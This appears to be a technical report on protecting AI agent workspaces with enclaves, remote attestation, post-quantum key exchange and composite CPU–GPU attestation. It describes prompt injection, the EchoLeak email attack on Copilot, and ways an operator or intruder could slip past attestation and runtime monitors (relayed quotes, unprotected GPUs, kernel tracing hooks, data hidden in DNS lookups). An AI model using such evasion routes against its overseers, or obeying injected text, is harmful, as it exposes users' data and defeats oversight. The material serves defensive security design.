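# Securing AI agent workspaces with trusted execution environments, post-quantum key exchange and composite attestation

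## Agent workspaces, enclaves and what a quantum computer would break

An AI agent is a program that gives a task to a large language model and carries out the steps the model chooses. It searches, runs commands, edits files and calls other services, often for hours without anyone watching each step. The agent workspace is the environment it runs in, made up of its code, files, memory of earlier sessions, credentials and connections to outside tools. An attacker who gains access to the workspace can read all of this or alter it to make the agent work for them.

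Many workspaces run on rented servers, where the operator and anyone who has broken into its systems control software beneath the workspace. Some processors can isolate a region of memory from the operator and sign evidence of which code runs there. Newer forms of key exchange should keep the connection private even from an attacker with a quantum computer. Work to combine these defences for agents is unfinished. Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026), in *When Agents Handle Secrets*, surveyed the hardware side and found some parts mature enough for targeted use, but no established end-to-end framework for combining them.

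### What a workspace contains

NVIDIA's *Secure Agent Workspace Reference Design*, last updated in June 2026, describes how companies can run their employees' agents on managed servers instead of laptops. Employees connect through a terminal, an editor or a browser. According to NVIDIA's *What Is Secure Agent Workspace?*, the workspace is a Linux or Windows machine that holds files, tools, agents and long-running processes. It has its own identity, a separate registered identity for the agent, and a signed delegation record. The record specifies the task, resources, tools and duration the employee has authorised for one engagement, and whether a human must approve writes.

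Each workspace is a virtual machine (VM) with a single user. A VM is a simulated computer, and many can share one physical server, where a program called the hypervisor keeps them apart. Containers would be lighter, but those on the same server share one operating system kernel. According to NVIDIA's *What Secure Agent Workspace Is Not*, workspaces use VMs because even an agent that only summarises email writes and executes code to do it, and code that escapes a container can reach other containers on the same kernel.

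Inside the VM, a sandbox restricts which files, processes and network addresses the agent can use. NVIDIA's *Reference Architecture* sets out the rules that must always hold. The agent never receives a raw password or API key, because a credential proxy adds it to each outgoing request. The agent can reach only hosts on a signed allowlist, and neither the agent nor the user can add a host while the agent is running. System binaries are read-only. People enter only through an access broker, which checks the company login and issues short-lived sessions.

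NVIDIA's *Always-on, Autonomous Agents, Now Safe for the AI Factory* lists three threats that the design addresses. The first is an accident, such as an agent deleting the wrong file. The second is prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a document or email redirect the agent. The third is an attacker who exploits a kernel bug to gain root, meaning full control of the operating system inside the VM. NVIDIA splits its defences into Phase I, which puts controls outside the VM, and Phase II, which adds the sandbox and a signed policy inside it.

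NVIDIA's *Security And Governance Model* considers an attacker who has root in the VM. Under Phase I, the remaining defences are outside the machine. Staff can spot odd traffic, stop the VM with a kill switch, revoke the employee's login and rebuild from a clean image. NVIDIA presents Phase II as surviving a compromised operating system, but its protection of secrets depends on where the credential proxy and the broker for model calls run. Both "can be hosted" where root in the VM cannot reach them, and NVIDIA lists hosting the proxy outside the VM under its profile for regulated customers. A proxy on the same kernel as the attacker would presumably protect much less.

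NVIDIA treats hypervisor compromise as out of scope and leaves it to the infrastructure provider. Hardware isolation from the host is an optional Phase II layer, and the customer has to integrate hardware attestation. No post-quantum key exchange appears in the security model or the architecture. The design therefore includes the managed VM, the sandbox, the credential proxy and the signed policy, and allows for an enclave without supplying one.

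Stopping there is reasonable for a company that owns its servers, but a poor choice for one that rents them. Forough and colleagues point out that a provider with hypervisor access can read model weights and user context in plain text, whatever the application does to protect them, and can copy conversation histories or change tool output before it reaches the agent. A credential proxy does not help, since the operator can read the proxy's memory too. NVIDIA has a different design for this situation, based on the open-source Confidential Containers project. The design treats the host operating system, the hypervisor and the cloud provider as untrusted and relies on the processor to keep them out.

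### Enclaves and confidential VMs

Ordinary encryption protects data on disk and on the network, but a processor has to decrypt data to work on it. *Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll, 2026), a draft from the US standards institute NIST, describes confidential computing as the way to protect data during processing. Its basic unit is the trusted execution environment (TEE), or enclave, which is a region of a machine that the processor isolates from the operating system, the hypervisor and the operator. The hardware encrypts the region's memory and blocks other software from reading it, even software that normally has full privileges.

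Intel's SGX enclaves protect selected parts of one application, while Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP and Arm CCA protect a whole virtual machine, called a confidential VM. The smaller SGX enclave leaves less code to trust. A confidential VM can run an existing agent with its shell, packages and operating system with few changes, but any flaw in that software is then inside the protected region. Agents install packages and run scripts all day, so in practice confidential VMs suit them better. NVIDIA's H100 processor extends similar protection to the memory of a GPU, the chip that usually runs the language model.

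*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) sorts the promises of such hardware under the classic headings of computer security. Enclaves aim to provide confidentiality, which means that outsiders cannot read the data, and integrity, which means that the program that ran is the intended one. They do not provide availability, because the operator can always switch the machine off. Purely mathematical alternatives include fully homomorphic encryption, which computes on data without decrypting it. Forough and colleagues put the computational overhead of these alternatives at a hundred to ten thousand times, which is too much for interactive work with large models.

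### One attestation, step by step

A remote client cannot see whether a machine has an enclave, so a dishonest operator could run an ordinary VM and call it confidential. Login credentials do not rule this out. *Who Governs the Machine? (2026)* observes that an agent can present valid identity documents while running a compromised model on tampered infrastructure. Remote attestation fills this gap by letting an enclave prove to the client what code it runs and on what hardware.

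In the NIST draft's worked example, a program in an Intel TDX machine on Microsoft's Azure cloud has to obtain the key to an encrypted machine-learning model. The example shows the whole procedure if one step is added at the start.

1. The client sends a nonce, a random number that it uses only once. Without it, an operator could replay evidence from last month, before somebody altered the machine. In Omega, the prototype that *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud (2025)* describes, the user sends a nonce with the request and gets it back inside the signed report.
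2. While the confidential VM loads, hardware and firmware take a hash of each piece of software: firmware, bootloader, operating system, application. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes completely if one bit of the input changes. Each of these hashes is a measurement.
3. Software in the enclave creates a key pair, keeps the private half and asks the hardware for a quote. The quote is a signed statement that holds the measurements and some data supplied by the caller. That data goes into a 64-byte field called report data, which has room for a hash of the nonce and the new public key. The NIST sample uses an RSA public key.
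4. The verifier, the party that checks the quote, examines the signature. The attestation key that made it has a certificate from the processor's manufacturer, so the verifier follows a chain of certificates up to a root key that the manufacturer publishes.
5. The verifier compares the measurements with the values it expects and reaches a verdict. In the sample an Intel service does the checking and issues a token, which the program takes to a key broker. The broker compares the token with its own list of reference values, and a separate key management system then applies a policy of its own.
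6. The broker encrypts the secret under the public key from step 3 and sends it. Only the enclave holds the private key that opens it.

In the sample, the secret is a decryption key for a model. For an agent workspace, it could be the key to the disk that holds the agent's files and memory, or the API keys that a credential proxy needs.

Step 6 has a weakness that the sample inherits from RSA. Someone who records the broker's reply could recover the model's key from it years later, if they can then break the connection's own encryption and compute the RSA private key from the public one. This attack would work even if the enclave and the attestation had both worked correctly.

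### What Shor's and Grover's algorithms do

RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography each depend on a calculation that is easy to do but hard to reverse. An RSA public key contains a number N, the product of two secret primes. An elliptic-curve public key is a point Q = kG, the sum of k copies of a public starting point G, where k is secret. Recovering the primes from N, or k from Q, takes an ordinary computer far too long. *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications (2026)* puts the best classical attack on RSA with a 2,048-bit N at about 2<sup>112</sup> operations.

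Peter Shor's 1994 algorithm turns both problems into a search for a repeating pattern. To factor N, it chooses a number a and uses the remainders left when successive powers of a are divided by N. These remainders repeat with some period r. If r is even, then (a<sup>r/2</sup> − 1)(a<sup>r/2</sup> + 1) is a multiple of N, and the greatest common divisor of N and one of the brackets is usually one of N's prime factors. For example, if N = 15 and a = 2, the remainders are 2, 4, 8, 1 and then repeat, so r = 4. The brackets are then 3 and 5, the prime factors of 15. If r is odd, or the common divisor is only 1 or N, the algorithm tries another a.

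The hard part is finding r when N has hundreds of digits. A quantum computer can process many exponents in superposition and use the quantum Fourier transform to extract the period. In the elliptic-curve case, the repeating pattern is two-dimensional. The value of xG + yQ is the same at (x, y) and (x + k, y − 1), so finding the pattern reveals k. According to *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms (2026)*, a large quantum computer solves both problems in polynomial time, which means that longer keys add only modestly to the work.

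No such computer exists yet. *Quantum Horizon (2026)* counts roughly 1,000 to 1,200 physical qubits (the quantum counterpart of bits) in the largest machines of 2026. Physical qubits make errors, so a machine has to combine many of them into each dependable "logical" qubit, and experiments have reached at most about a hundred of those. What has moved quickly is the estimate of how many an attack needs:

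- For 2,048-bit RSA, a 2021 estimate called for 20 million physical qubits and eight hours. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits (2026)* gets by with 22,593 qubits and 3.14 days, on a type of qubit that suppresses one kind of error by construction.
- For a 256-bit elliptic curve, *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities (2026)*, from Google, the Ethereum Foundation and Stanford, arrives at fewer than half a million physical qubits of a more conventional kind, with a running time of minutes.

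These figures assume different hardware, none of it built at that scale. A 2022 estimate that *Quantum Horizon* also cites put the requirement at 317 million qubits to break the curve within an hour. The estimates don't establish when a quantum computer will be able to break the curve, but they show that better algorithms can cut the requirement steeply even if the hardware doesn't improve.

Cryptography may also be broken without a quantum computer. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and saw no immediate threat to the public. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, the head of the network company Cloudflare, who had been briefed and advised people to assume that anything using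 RSA or elliptic curves is affected. Whether a quantum computer or new mathematics breaks a private key makes little difference to a workspace, and the same defence largely covers both, provided the replacement algorithms are secure.

The replacements are two US standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures. Both are built on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Anthropic and OpenAI say the weaknesses they found do not affect these standards. But Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that separate work by Anthropic, published the same week, weakened the mathematics behind both. That work does not break either standard in practice, but the company called itself "somewhat less confident" in them over the long run. This is a good reason to use hybrid key exchange, which mixes a classical and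 a post-quantum secret so that an attacker must break both.

Ciphers such as AES and hashes such as SHA-2 are much less vulnerable to quantum computers, because they have no hidden period for Shor's algorithm to find. The best general quantum attack on them is Grover's algorithm, which searches through possible keys in about the square root of the usual number of attempts. Sarah D. and Peter C. (2024), in *on practical cost of grover*, put the attack on AES with a 256-bit key at about 2<sup>128</sup> quantum queries, compared with 2<sup>256</sup> classical ones. Valsorda, in *Quantum Computers Are Not a Threat to 128-bit Symmetric Keys*, calls it a misconception that every key must therefore double in length. Grover's steps have to run one after another, and sharing the search among a hundred machines makes it only ten times faster, so the theoretical saving is very hard to turn into a real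 attack. The same reasoning applies to the hashes in a quote, but the quote's signature is vulnerable.

### Recorded traffic and forged signatures

*Post-Quantum Cryptography*, a guide from the US National Security Agency, distinguishes two threats, "Harvest Now, Decrypt Later" and "Trust Now, Forge Later". They require different fixes on different schedules.

Harvesting means recording encrypted traffic now and decrypting it when that becomes possible. According to the agency's advisory of 2 December 2026, which Tsai reproduces, adversaries are already doing this. When a client connects to a workspace over a classical key exchange, the two sides exchange public values over the network and use them to derive the session key. An adversary who records those values with the traffic can later recover the key by running Shor's algorithm on a quantum computer. Upgrading the key exchange in 2032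 would not protect a conversation recorded in 2026. The harm depends on what was recorded. An API key that its owner has since replaced is useless to the adversary, but source code, medical records and an agent's memory of its user may stay sensitive for decades.

To forge a quote, by contrast, an attacker needs the capability at the time of the connection, so a client that checked an honest quote in 2026 loses nothing if someone can forge one in 2035. This leaves less extra time than it seems to, because processors stay in service for years and their signing keys are hard to replace. An attack that takes three days is also fast enough to break a manufacturer's root key that stays valid for years, even though it is too slow to interrupt a handshake that takes a fraction of a second.

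Governments have started setting deadlines for both repairs. Otto reports that new purchases for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027, and that an executive order has moved the deadline for the whole federal government from 2035 to 2030. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to migrate their own systems in the first half of 2027.

### Five adversaries

Whether a workspace is secure depends on who is attacking it. Five kinds of attacker account for most threats, and a real attacker may combine several.

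- A network recorder copies everything that passes between client and workspace, changes nothing, and waits for the means to decrypt it.
- A malicious cloud operator controls the host operating system, the hypervisor, the storage and the network. It can pause or restart the workspace, replay old messages and send a client to a different machine. An outsider who has broken into an honest provider counts as the same adversary.
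- An attacker with physical access can open the server and attach equipment to it, for example to the wires between processor and memory. This may yield the attestation key itself. A cloud operator's own technicians are well placed to try.
- A live quantum-capable adversary already has a large quantum computer when the client connects. It can forge any RSA or elliptic-curve signature, including those in the manufacturer's certificate chain.
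- Hostile text reaches the agent through a web page, an email or the output of a tool. Its author needs no access to the machine. In the EchoLeak attack of 2025, which Forough and colleagues cite, one malicious email could make Microsoft's Copilot leak sensitive data without a click from the user. An enclave would have run the same agent faithfully, and its quote would have passed every check.

### Four links

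Attestation and key exchange protect a client only if they are linked. The chain between the client's connection and the code in the workspace can break in four places.

The code-to-quote link connects a measurement to software that somebody has examined. A hash only identifies a build. If the client has no trustworthy list of good builds, or if part of the agent loads after the hardware has taken its measurements, a valid quote can cover an agent nobody has reviewed.

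The link between devices matters because a workspace seldom runs on a single chip. In NVIDIA's design, the language model receives prompts full of private context and may run on a GPU passed through to the VM or on a hosted service elsewhere. Forough and colleagues warn that a boundary around one component does not automatically extend to the rest. For example, an operator could pair a properly attested processor with a GPU that has its protections turned off. Composite attestation is meant to prevent this by combining the evidence from both into a single verdict.

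The link between a quote and the client's connection is easy to overlook. Anyone who receives a quote can pass it on, so a malicious operator could run one honest enclave, collect its quote, and show it to a client whose encrypted connection ends on another machine. The nonce does not prevent this, since the operator can forward it to the enclave. The client needs proof that the key protecting its connection belongs to the enclave that produced the quote, so the enclave includes its public key in the report data.

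The other three links depend on the link from the maker's key to the quote, because the client can trust the measurements, device evidence and report data only if it can trust the signature over them. An attacker who extracts an attestation key from a chip, or uses Shor's algorithm to compute a classical one from its certificate, can sign whatever measurements and report data the client expects, so every check passes even on a machine with no enclave.

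## Code identity: what the enclave hashes, and whether SHA-512 is needed

A build's code identity is the measurement, or set of measurements, that a verifier uses to recognise it. A longer hash makes it harder to produce a different build with the same identity, but it doesn't make anyone more likely to examine the software.

### What each platform hashes

The main platforms all use hash functions from SHA-2, a family of US standards. SHA-256 produces 32 bytes, SHA-384 produces 48 and SHA-512 produces 64.

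| Platform | Measurements | Hash | Can software add to them after launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | MRENCLAVE: the enclave part of one application | SHA-256 | No |
| Intel TDX | MRTD: the VM's initial memory. RTMR0 to RTMR3: software loaded later | SHA-384 | Only to the RTMRs |
| AMD SEV-SNP | One launch measurement of the VM's initial memory | SHA-384 | No |
| AWS Nitro | PCR0: the whole image. PCR1: kernel and boot files. PCR2: applications | SHA-384 | Not to these three |
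| Arm CCA | One initial measurement and four extensible ones | SHA-256 or SHA-512 | Only to the extensible ones |

Fuhry's *Intel® TDX Deep Dive* distinguishes two kinds of measurement register. MRTD shows that the VM booted from the expected image, and the RTMRs cover whatever software adds while the VM runs. In practice, MRTD often covers little more than the virtual firmware. The firmware then loads a bootloader, which loads a kernel, and each stage records the next in an RTMR before starting it.

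The hardware does not fix what goes into each RTMR. According to Distrust, a security firm developing an enclave operating system called EnclaveOS, the usual convention is firmware in RTMR0, the bootloader in RTMR1, the kernel in RTMR2 and application-defined data in RTMR3. Phala's *Attestation Integration*, a guide to a system that releases keys to attested VMs, lists the kernel in RTMR0, its command line in RTMR1 and startup scripts in RTMR2. A verifier therefore needs the layout as well as the expected values.

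SEV-SNP has a single measurement and no register for what the VM loads later, so designers put the hash of each stage inside the previous stage. The measured firmware image contains hashes of the kernel and its command line, and the command line contains a hash that covers the whole system disk. If the operator alters one block of the disk, the kernel finds a mismatch when it reads that block and returns an error.

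A Nitro enclave is an isolated VM that Amazon's hypervisor carves out of a rented server. Besides the three registers in the table, Distrust lists three more. PCR3 identifies the access role, PCR4 identifies the server instance that the enclave belongs to, and PCR8 identifies the certificate that signed the image. A client could check PCR8 alone and accept any build the publisher signs. This makes updates easy, but the client then trusts whoever holds the signing key instead of a particular program.

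Arm calls its confidential VMs realms. The specification from Arm (2024) offers SHA-256 and SHA-512 for measuring them. It does not offer SHA-384, although the evidence format has room for a 48-byte value. Mujawar (2026), in *[PATCH 2/3] arm64*, proposed adding the same two options to the Linux kernel in April 2026. These details may change, since Mathew (2026), in *RMMv2.0 implementation plan for TF-RMM*, reported a beta of the next version with breaking changes.

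Arm offers SHA-512 as an option, but a client cannot assume that a realm uses it, because the host selects the algorithm when it creates the realm and a given machine may not support both algorithms. The evidence includes a field identifying the algorithm, and a client that requires SHA-512 has to check that field.

### How an extend register chains hashes

A register that software can add to must not let software erase what is already there. The extend operation achieves this by joining the new input to the register's current value and storing the hash of the two together. On TDX, with ‖ meaning "followed by", three inputs give:

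- R<sub>0</sub> = 48 zero bytes
- R<sub>1</sub> = SHA-384(R<sub>0</sub> ‖ d<sub>1</sub>)
- R<sub>2</sub> = SHA-384(R<sub>1</sub> ‖ d<sub>2</sub>)
- R<sub>3</sub> = SHA-384(R<sub>2</sub> ‖ d<sub>3</sub>)

Here d<sub>1</sub>, d<sub>2</sub> and d<sub>3</sub> might be hashes of the agent program, its tool list and a malicious plug-in. Once the plug-in is running, it can extend the register again, but it cannot return the register to R<sub>2</sub> without finding an input that hashes to that value. This protection works only if something recorded the plug-in before it started.

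The final value depends on every input and on their order, but nobody can recover the inputs from it. The workspace therefore sends an event log, a list of the inputs. The verifier starts from zero, repeats the calculation and compares the result with the register in the quote. The log needs no separate signature, because any change to it changes the result. Phala's verifier does this for RTMR3, which covers a hash of the application's configuration and the identity of the running instance.

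Arm builds its initial measurement in a similar way. Each time the host adds a measured page of memory or a virtual processor that is ready to run, Arm's trusted firmware hashes a short description of the step that includes the previous measurement. Adding the same pages in a different order gives a different result, so Arm requires the realm's owner and the host to agree on the order beforehand. The host can also add a page without having its contents measured, so the owner must make sure that the agreed sequence measures every page that matters.

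### What it costs to find a matching hash

To run a doctored agent in place of an honest one, a malicious cloud operator must make it match the measurement of the existing honest build, which cryptographers call finding a second preimage. With a hash of *n* bits, this takes about 2<sup>n</sup> attempts on ordinary computers, or about 2<sup>n/2</sup> steps with Grover's algorithm on a quantum computer. Finding a preimage, which is any input that produces a given hash, takes about the same effort.

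A dishonest publisher has more freedom because it makes both builds. It can prepare a harmless version and a malicious one, and vary some meaningless bytes in each until a harmless variant has the same hash as a malicious one. It then sends the harmless build to the auditors and the malicious one to its customers. Finding such a match, called a collision, takes much less computation, because 2<sup>n/2</sup> variants of each build give 2<sup>n</sup> pairs, each with one chance in 2<sup>n</sup> of matching.

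Attackers have used collisions, but only against weaker hash functions. The makers of the Flame spyware, discovered in 2012, used a collision in the old MD5 hash to forge a Microsoft code-signing certificate. An agent workspace gives a publisher an unusually good place to hide the meaningless bytes. A reviewer would question a block of random data in source code, but a file of model weights holds billions of numbers that nobody can read, and small changes to a few of them have no visible effect.

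| Hash | Preimage, classical | Preimage, Grover | Collision, classical | Collision, quantum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHA-256 | 2<sup>256</sup> | 2<sup>128</sup> | 2<sup>128</sup> | about 2<sup>85</sup> |
| SHA-384 | 2<sup>384</sup> | 2<sup>192</sup> | 2<sup>192</sup> | 2<sup>128</sup> |
| SHA-512 | 2<sup>512</sup> | 2<sup>256</sup> | 2<sup>256</sup> | about 2<sup>171</sup> |

The last column comes from an algorithm by Gilles Brassard, Peter Høyer and Alain Tapp. The attacker first hashes 2<sup>n/3</sup> inputs and stores the results in a table. Grover's algorithm then searches for a new input whose hash is in the table. Since the table holds 2<sup>n/3</sup> of the 2<sup>n</sup> possible hashes, a random input matches one with probability 2<sup>−2n/3</sup>. Grover's algorithm therefore needs about 2<sup>n/3</sup> steps, the square root of 2<sup>2n/3</sup>.

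The figure of 2<sup>85</sup> understates the strength of SHA-256. The table alone would need about 2<sup>90</sup> (10<sup>27</sup>) bytes, thousands of times more than all the storage in the world, and the quantum computer would have to look up many entries in superposition. In 2009 the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein argued that anyone with that much hardware would do better with a classical attack. An attacker who could build 2<sup>85</sup> memory cells could instead build a comparable number of simple processors and divide the search among them. Each processor would finish after about 2<sup>43</sup> steps, while the quantum search needs 2<sup>85</sup> sequential steps.

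Finding a SHA-256 collision therefore still requires about 2<sup>128</sup> hashes in practice. At 10<sup>21</sup> hashes a second, roughly the speed of the whole Bitcoin network, that would take about ten billion years.

### A manifest for an agent workspace

A publisher may want a single value to represent everything an agent starts with, for example the runtime image, the list of tools, the policy, the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before any user message) and the model weights. The publisher can combine these five items as follows.

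1. Hash each item with SHA-512, which gives five digests of 64 bytes.
2. Write a short label such as "agent-manifest-v1", followed by the five digests in a fixed order. The label has 17 bytes and the digests have 320, so the manifest is 337 bytes long.
3. Hash the manifest with SHA-512. The result, D, is 64 bytes long.

In one line, D = SHA-512(label ‖ h<sub>runtime</sub> ‖ h<sub>tools</sub> ‖ h<sub>policy</sub> ‖ h<sub>prompt</sub> ‖ h<sub>weights</sub>).

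Hashing the items separately keeps the boundaries between them. If the publisher simply joined the files and hashed the result, someone could move the last paragraph of the policy to the start of the system prompt without changing D. Separate digests also show which item differs when a check fails, and let the publisher change the prompt without rehashing hundreds of gigabytes of weights.

D fills the 64-byte report data field of an SGX, TDX or SEV-SNP quote, and the 64-byte challenge field on Arm, but this field must also cover the nonce and the enclave's public key. The enclave can instead put SHA-512(D ‖ nonce ‖ key) there and send D separately. The client recomputes this hash, which has the full strength of SHA-512.

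The enclave's own software fills in the report data and the hardware does not check its contents, so a malicious program in a genuine enclave could copy D from the publisher's website. A verifier can therefore trust D only if the quote also identifies a loader that correctly hashes the five items before it starts the agent. On TDX, SEV-SNP and Nitro, SHA-384 measurements identify that loader. A publisher who could find a SHA-384 collision could make two loaders with the same measurement, one of which reports a false D. The chain as a whole is therefore no stronger than SHA-384, however long D is.

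The loader could also extend D into RTMR3 on TDX. A program that later takes over the VM can request a new quote with different report data, but it cannot remove D from the register. However, the TDX extend operation accepts only 48 bytes, so the loader has to truncate D or hash it again with SHA-384, and the register itself holds only 48 bytes. This reduces the work needed to find a collision classically, or a preimage with Grover's algorithm, from 2<sup>256</sup> to 2<sup>192</sup>.

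Arm's extend command accepts up to 64 bytes. In a realm that uses SHA-512, the loader's measurement and the register that records D both keep their full length, so Arm is the only one of these platforms that can use SHA-512 at every step. If the host creates the realm with SHA-256, finding a collision takes 2<sup>128</sup> operations, fewer than on TDX.

### Whether any rule or attack calls for SHA-512

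CNSA 2.0, the set of rules for US national security systems, is the strictest that many suppliers have to meet. NSA's *The Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 and Quantum Computing FAQ* (2024) accepts either SHA-384 or SHA-512 at every classification level. NSA considers SHA-384 strong enough and allows SHA-512 because designers often prefer it for performance. That reason is slightly odd, since SHA-384 is the same computation with different starting values and the last 16 bytes of the output cut off. NSA also warns customers to make sure that SHA-512 does not cause interoperability problems.

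NSA's rules leave out SHA-256 as a general-purpose hash, so an SGX enclave's measurement or a realm measured with SHA-256 would seem not to meet them. TDX, SEV-SNP and Nitro use an approved hash length. NSA does not impose the rules on anyone else. A 2006 policy listed by NIST (2022) lets US federal agencies use any SHA-2 function, including SHA-256, for all applications that need a secure hash.

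The best argument for a longer hash than SHA-384 is that hashing a message with SHA-384 before signing it can lower the security of the result. *ML-DSA-87, SHA-384, and CNSA 2.0* (Mueller and Andersen, 2024) discusses this problem for ML-DSA-87, the strongest version of the post-quantum signature standard. NIST ranks such algorithms in five security levels. ML-DSA-87 is at level 5, and level 4 means roughly as hard to break as finding a SHA-384 collision. Mueller concluded that the digest must have at least 512 bits to match the signature's level. Andersen agreed that a SHA-384 digest lowers the combination to level 4, but noted that NSA seems to accept this.

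Mueller is right about matching strengths, but the point makes little difference to a workspace, because finding a collision is infeasible whether it takes 2<sup>192</sup> or 2<sup>256</sup> operations. A mathematical advance is a fair worry after the announcement from Anthropic and OpenAI, but the extra length may not protect against one, because SHA-384 and SHA-512 share nearly all their internals and an attack on one would probably damage the other. SHA-3 has a different design and would protect better, but NSA allows it only in narrow cases such as integrity checks inside a vendor's own hardware.

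SHA-384 is therefore enough. SHA-512 is a sensible choice for the manifest because it adds no overhead and fits the field, but rejecting TDX or SEV-SNP over their 48-byte registers would be a mistake. A live quantum-capable adversary would forge the signature rather than attack the hash, since TDX quotes are signed with a 256-bit elliptic-curve key, according to Intel (2023).

A supplier can also easily use SHA-512 for the manifest and leave shorter hashes elsewhere. Container tools usually identify images by SHA-256. Phala's system on Google's cloud uses a SHA-256 hash to tie Google's evidence about the boot process to Intel's quote. Neither use is dangerous today, but a supplier that claims CNSA 2.0 strength would have to find and replace these shorter hashes.

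### Reproducible builds and reference values

Suppose an auditor has approved an agent's source code, and a client has received a quote with a 48-byte measurement. The client would still have to take the publisher's word that the measured program came from the audited source, because two people who compile the same source can get different hashes. Compilers often write the time, a folder name or an arbitrary file order into the finished program.

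Reproducible builds solve this problem. The developers fix the version of every compiler and library, set the clock to a constant date and sort the files, so that anyone who compiles the source gets the same program byte for byte. Several people can then rebuild it independently and publish the measurement they expect. Distrust builds EnclaveOS this way and also builds the compilers from source, since a compromised compiler could put the same back door into everyone's copy. EnclaveOS is a proof of concept that runs only on Nitro, but Distrust reports that two production projects, QuorumOS and Nautilus, have adapted the approach.

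Rebuilding the image is not always enough to reproduce the measurement. On Arm, the initial measurement also depends on which processor features the host selected and the order in which it added the pages. On SEV-SNP, it also depends on the number of virtual processors. If the cloud provider supplies the virtual firmware without its source, nobody outside can rebuild it, so the client has to accept the provider's measurement. Model weights are even harder to reproduce, because retraining a large model is too expensive for an auditor and would rarely give identical numbers. The hash of a weights file therefore only shows that the client is getting the same file that other people tested.

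Someone also has to publish the list of approved measurements, and whoever controls that list controls which software clients accept. Phala's system keeps the list on a blockchain. Its key service releases keys only to software whose measurements are on the list, and every change to the application's code requires a new entry, which must go through a governance process. A public list makes it hard for a publisher to approve a special build for one victim without leaving a trace, but someone has to monitor the list to notice it.

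*A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different abuse, in which an insider with valid deployment credentials approves tampered software. The draft, published by the US research organisation MITRE, splits the list so that the platform vendor sets the values for the kernel, the operating system and the monitoring tools, and the customer can add values only for its own applications. Even a customer's administrator therefore cannot approve a modified kernel.

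Old entries also have to come off the list. A build with a known security hole still produces its correct measurement, so an operator could deliberately run last year's version and exploit the hole. Spina and colleagues guard against this for firmware by requiring a minimum version. Agent builds need the same rule, and it matters more for them because agent software changes so often.

### What changes after the measurement

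A measurement describes software at the moment it loads. Spina and colleagues point out that a workload can pass attestation at boot and later load unauthorised code or acquire a rootkit (malware that hides inside the kernel). The launch measurement in the quote would not change.

Arm describes how a host could destroy a page of a realm's initial image after it has been measured and replace it with one whose contents are unknown. If the realm then asked to accept the whole address range as its own memory, its contents would no longer match its measurement. The realm can prevent this by setting an option that makes the request fail for any page the host has destroyed, so the guarantee that memory matches the measurement depends partly on the realm's own startup code.

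An agent's workspace is hard to identify by hash because the agent changes it as part of its job, installing packages, writing scripts and saving notes for its next session. A hash of the Python interpreter stays the same whatever script the interpreter runs. The loader could extend a register with each new tool or script before running it, but the final value would then depend on everything the agent had done, so no published list could contain it. The verifier would have to replay the log and judge every entry. SEV-SNP has no such register, so the workspace would first need a software substitute.

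Spina and colleagues propose checking the workload while it runs, every 60 seconds by default. Software inside the enclave hashes important kernel tables, lists the loaded kernel modules and compares new processes and outgoing connections with an allowlist. It then publishes a signed verdict, so the raw evidence can stay in the enclave.

This would catch clumsy intrusions, but the draft acknowledges gaps. An attacker with enough privilege can attach hooks through the kernel's tracing tools without altering the tables that the software hashes. Data can also leave through permitted channels, for example hidden in the domain names a program looks up. A minute is also long enough to copy an API key. The allowlist will be hard to write for a coding agent, because the draft treats an unexpected command shell as a sign of attack and coding agents open shells routinely.

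These checks can also miss hostile text, because the manifest fixes the agent's initial system prompt but cannot cover the text the model receives afterward.

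## Composite attestation: one verdict on an Intel confidential VM and its NVIDIA GPUs

The measurements described so far cover a processor and the software it runs. If a workspace hosts its own language model, most of the computation happens on a GPU. A TDX quote contains nothing about the GPU, so the client needs composite attestation of both the confidential VM and the GPU.

*EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri et al., 2026) defines a format for the combined verdict in Microsoft's Azure cloud. It is an Internet-Draft, a working paper for the body that standardises internet protocols. Kostal and colleagues work for Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA but submitted the draft as individuals, so it has no formal standing. The draft covers the confidential VM, its boot process and its GPUs, and provides a key for delivering secrets. It has no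 field for an agent's identity and specifies no post-quantum cryptography.

### What a CPU quote leaves out

A GPU sits outside the processor's enclave and cannot read the enclave's memory (Red Hat, 2026), so the VM has to copy data to it. The GPU needs this data in plain text to compute on it (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, 2025). In the GPU's ordinary mode, an administrator on the host can read its memory over PCIe, the connection between processor and GPU. An operator who pairs a genuine confidential VM with an unprotected GPU can therefore read the model weights and the agent's prompts as soon as they reach the GPU.

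NVIDIA's confidential mode closes this path. The GPU blocks the host from a protected region of GPU memory, and the driver inside the VM encrypts data for the GPU with keys the two have negotiated. Gu and colleagues tested the block on an H100 by reading about four million register addresses from the host. With the mode on, the share that returned a non-zero value fell from 7.94% to 0.02%, or 1,042 addresses, and no public document explains what those addresses do.

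Gu and colleagues found that the driver encrypts the contents of its commands to the GPU's control processor but leaves most of the surrounding metadata readable. A malicious host can follow the commands' progress and may be able to reorder, repeat or drop them. Attestation would not reveal this weakness because the genuine driver behaves this way. The path that ordinary GPU programs use remains unassessed because NVIDIA keeps that software closed.

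### How a GPU proves its state

A GPU in confidential mode can produce a signed report of its own. Gu and colleagues reconstructed the procedure for the H100:

1. The verifier sends the GPU a nonce. In EnclaveX, a platform that Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026), in *ENCLAVEX*, built from TDX and an H200 GPU, software inside the confidential VM does this.
2. The GPU signs a report with its attestation key. It derives this key at boot from a secret burned into the chip and from measurements of its firmware. A permanent device key, which NVIDIA certifies, signs the certificate for the attestation key.
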